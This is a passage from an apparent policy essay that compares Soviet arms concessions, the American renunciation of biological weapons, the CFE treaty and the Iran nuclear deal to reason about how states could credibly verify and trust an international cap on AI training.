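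The sceptical official might be right that the cap is easy to fake, since a secret military project could preserve much of the American lead. The reasoning is suspect only because the official's estimate changed after the cap appeared. A leading state could make such revisions harder by asking sceptical governments beforehand which measures would convince them, and how strongly. A government that had publicly named an equal cap with international inspectors as a good test would find it awkward to call it meaningless a year later.

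### Gorbachev's concessions

In the late 1980s, Western leaders had to decide whether Gorbachev wanted to end the Cold War or only to gain time. The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in 1987.

Later Soviet concessions were harder to dismiss. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the last left a year later.

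On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, about a tenth of the total. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It asked the West for nothing in return.

Some Western leaders had changed their minds well before this speech. In 1984, before Gorbachev took power, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said she could do business with him. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, West Germany's foreign minister, urged the West in early 1987 to take Gorbachev at his word. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but said in Moscow in May 1988 that he had been talking about another era. The troop cuts can't have caused any of these changes, though the missile treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan may have influenced Reagan.

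Others remained doubtful after the speech. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, said the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. The administration spent months reviewing its policy. In April the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, predicted that Gorbachev would probably fail and that a more hostile leader would replace him.

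The doubters may have engaged in motivated reasoning, but they also had good arguments. The Soviet economy was in trouble, so even a hostile government might have wanted to save money on its army for a few years. After the cuts, the Soviet Union and its allies would still have more than twice as many tanks in Europe as the West, by NATO's count. Cheney's prediction was about the type shift problem, since no sacrifice by Gorbachev could show what his successor would want.

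Soviet restraint in 1989 did more to persuade the Bush administration. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks as communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. This was a much greater sacrifice than disbanding six divisions, because the Soviet Union was losing the territory those divisions had been there to hold. By the time Bush met Gorbachev in Malta that December, he was ready to support Gorbachev's reforms and speed up arms control talks.

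### The American renunciation of biological weapons

An earlier act of American restraint reassured its audience much less. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins the following February. The army destroyed the stocks over the next few years, and much of Fort Detrick, the programme's main centre, became a cancer research laboratory.

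The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It banned the development and possession of these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

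Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected that year, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass Moscow false information about a secret biological programme. If so, one part of the American government was undermining a signal that another part was trying to send.

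The United States did not fully obey its own order. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that it should have destroyed. This was far from a weapons programme, but it would have confirmed a suspicious Soviet official's belief that American promises could not be trusted.

Soviet disbelief may not explain the whole expansion. Some Soviet scientists and generals wanted to exploit new methods in genetics, and they would have had even more to gain if the United States really had stopped. Claiming that the United States must be cheating was also a convenient way to ask for money. The case therefore shows that a costly and largely genuine renunciation can fail to bring restraint in return, but not how much of that failure was due to distrust.

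### Why one signal persuaded more people

| | Soviet concessions, 1987–89 | American renunciation, from 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, and satellites could track departing tanks | Outsiders could see stocks destroyed but could not rule out a hidden laboratory |
| Reversibility | New missiles and divisions would take years to build | A small laboratory could resume work quickly |
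| Repetition | Several concessions in different areas over two years | One main decision, followed by a treaty without inspections |
| Harm to the sender's military options | A surprise attack in Europe became harder | The United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons |

The last row of the table may matter most to a sceptic. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons would deter an attack anyway. An aggressive American government could have given up biological weapons for the same reasons, so the renunciation was weak evidence of peaceful aims, even to a Soviet official who believed it was real. By contrast, Gorbachev withdrew troops and tanks that an invasion of Western Europe would have required.

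Repeated Soviet concessions helped because each one ruled out another way that deceit could have passed for good faith. A government that wanted only to save money might leave Afghanistan, and one that wanted to divide NATO might give up missiles in Europe. By late 1989 a sceptic needed a separate explanation for each concession, and for why Soviet troops had let allied governments fall.

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the audiences were also very different. Western governments faced a free press and voters who wanted lower defence spending, while the Soviet leadership faced neither and its secret services had reasons to report the worst.

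An AI cap would share features with both cases. Outsiders can see a large data centre more easily than a germ laboratory. But a state can resume training a model the day after it stops, so a pause is much easier to reverse than disbanding a tank division. Washington could make a cap harder to reverse by moving chips abroad as a deposit. It could also follow the cap with further steps, such as ending a reserved list of licences, to give sceptics more than one decision to judge.

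Measures are most likely to persuade a wary government when they reduce what the leading state could do to it. China would learn more about American motives from limits on the largest American training runs than from the retirement of an old model that no company still needed.

### Terms that are safe whatever the motive

A sceptical state may sign a treaty without believing in its partner's good motives, because the treaty can reduce the loss that an unreliable partner would cause. By Martin's formula, a smaller loss lowers the chance of reliability that the state requires before it signs. The earlier examples mostly tried to raise the state's estimate of that chance instead.

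Suppose that signing an agreement with the United States would bring Brazil a gain of 10 if the United States is reliable and a loss of 10 if it is not. Brazil should sign only if it thinks the chance that the United States is reliable is at least 50 percent. If better terms cut the possible loss to 4, the required chance falls to 29 percent. A Brazilian government that had estimated the chance at 30 percent from the start could then sign without having changed its mind about the United States. If the terms removed the possible loss entirely, even a government that was almost certain the United States was unreliable could sign.

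NATO followed this approach with Soviet tanks. A treaty of November 1990 limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each in Europe, with similar ceilings for artillery and aircraft, and gave both sides the right to inspect. NATO governments could judge the treaty safe without deciding whether Gorbachev was sincere or who might succeed him, because a hostile Soviet government would have had to rebuild its forces first, and the West would probably have noticed in time.

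For Brazil, safe terms might include licences for any company that met published standards, and a right to ignore the closed list if American laboratories refused inspection. These terms could reduce the harm to Brazil if the United States proved unreliable. China's safety under a common cap would depend mainly on whether inspectors could detect an American breach, and Chinese developers could resume their own training, before the breach gave the United States a decisive advantage. If detection took two months and resuming took four, China would be safe as long as the United States needed more than six months to gain that advantage.

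By the same calculation, this approach fails if a breach could give the United States decisive power in three months. A right to resume training would then not protect China, which would have to judge American intentions after all. Faster inspections would help only if China could also respond faster. Powell's commitment problem arises whenever power can shift faster than the weaker state can react.

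Negotiators also can't write a safeguard for a question nobody has thought of yet, such as how to treat a new way of building AI that uses few chips. An expiry date only limits the damage.

An offer of safe terms may still be evidence of motive. A protectionist government would want Brazil to remain exposed, because it hopes to profit from Brazil's weakness later. The United States would give up that opportunity by agreeing to terms that protect Brazil, and a sincere government does not need it. Brazil could therefore accept the terms for its own protection and grow more trusting as it saw the United States keep them.

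The nuclear agreement with Iran shows how hard it is for verification to replace trust. President Barack Obama said in 2015 that the deal was "not built on trust; it is built on verification". Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. Many of the deal's American critics remained unconvinced, partly because they expected Iran to cheat in secret or wait until some of the limits expired.

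In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and restored its sanctions. The deal had given Washington a quick way to punish Iranian violations, but it gave Iran little protection if Washington left. Iran could respond only by enriching more uranium again, which it began doing the following year. Under an AI treaty, a country such as Brazil would need a better remedy if a leading AI state withdrew, such as chips already on Brazilian soil or money already in an independent fund.
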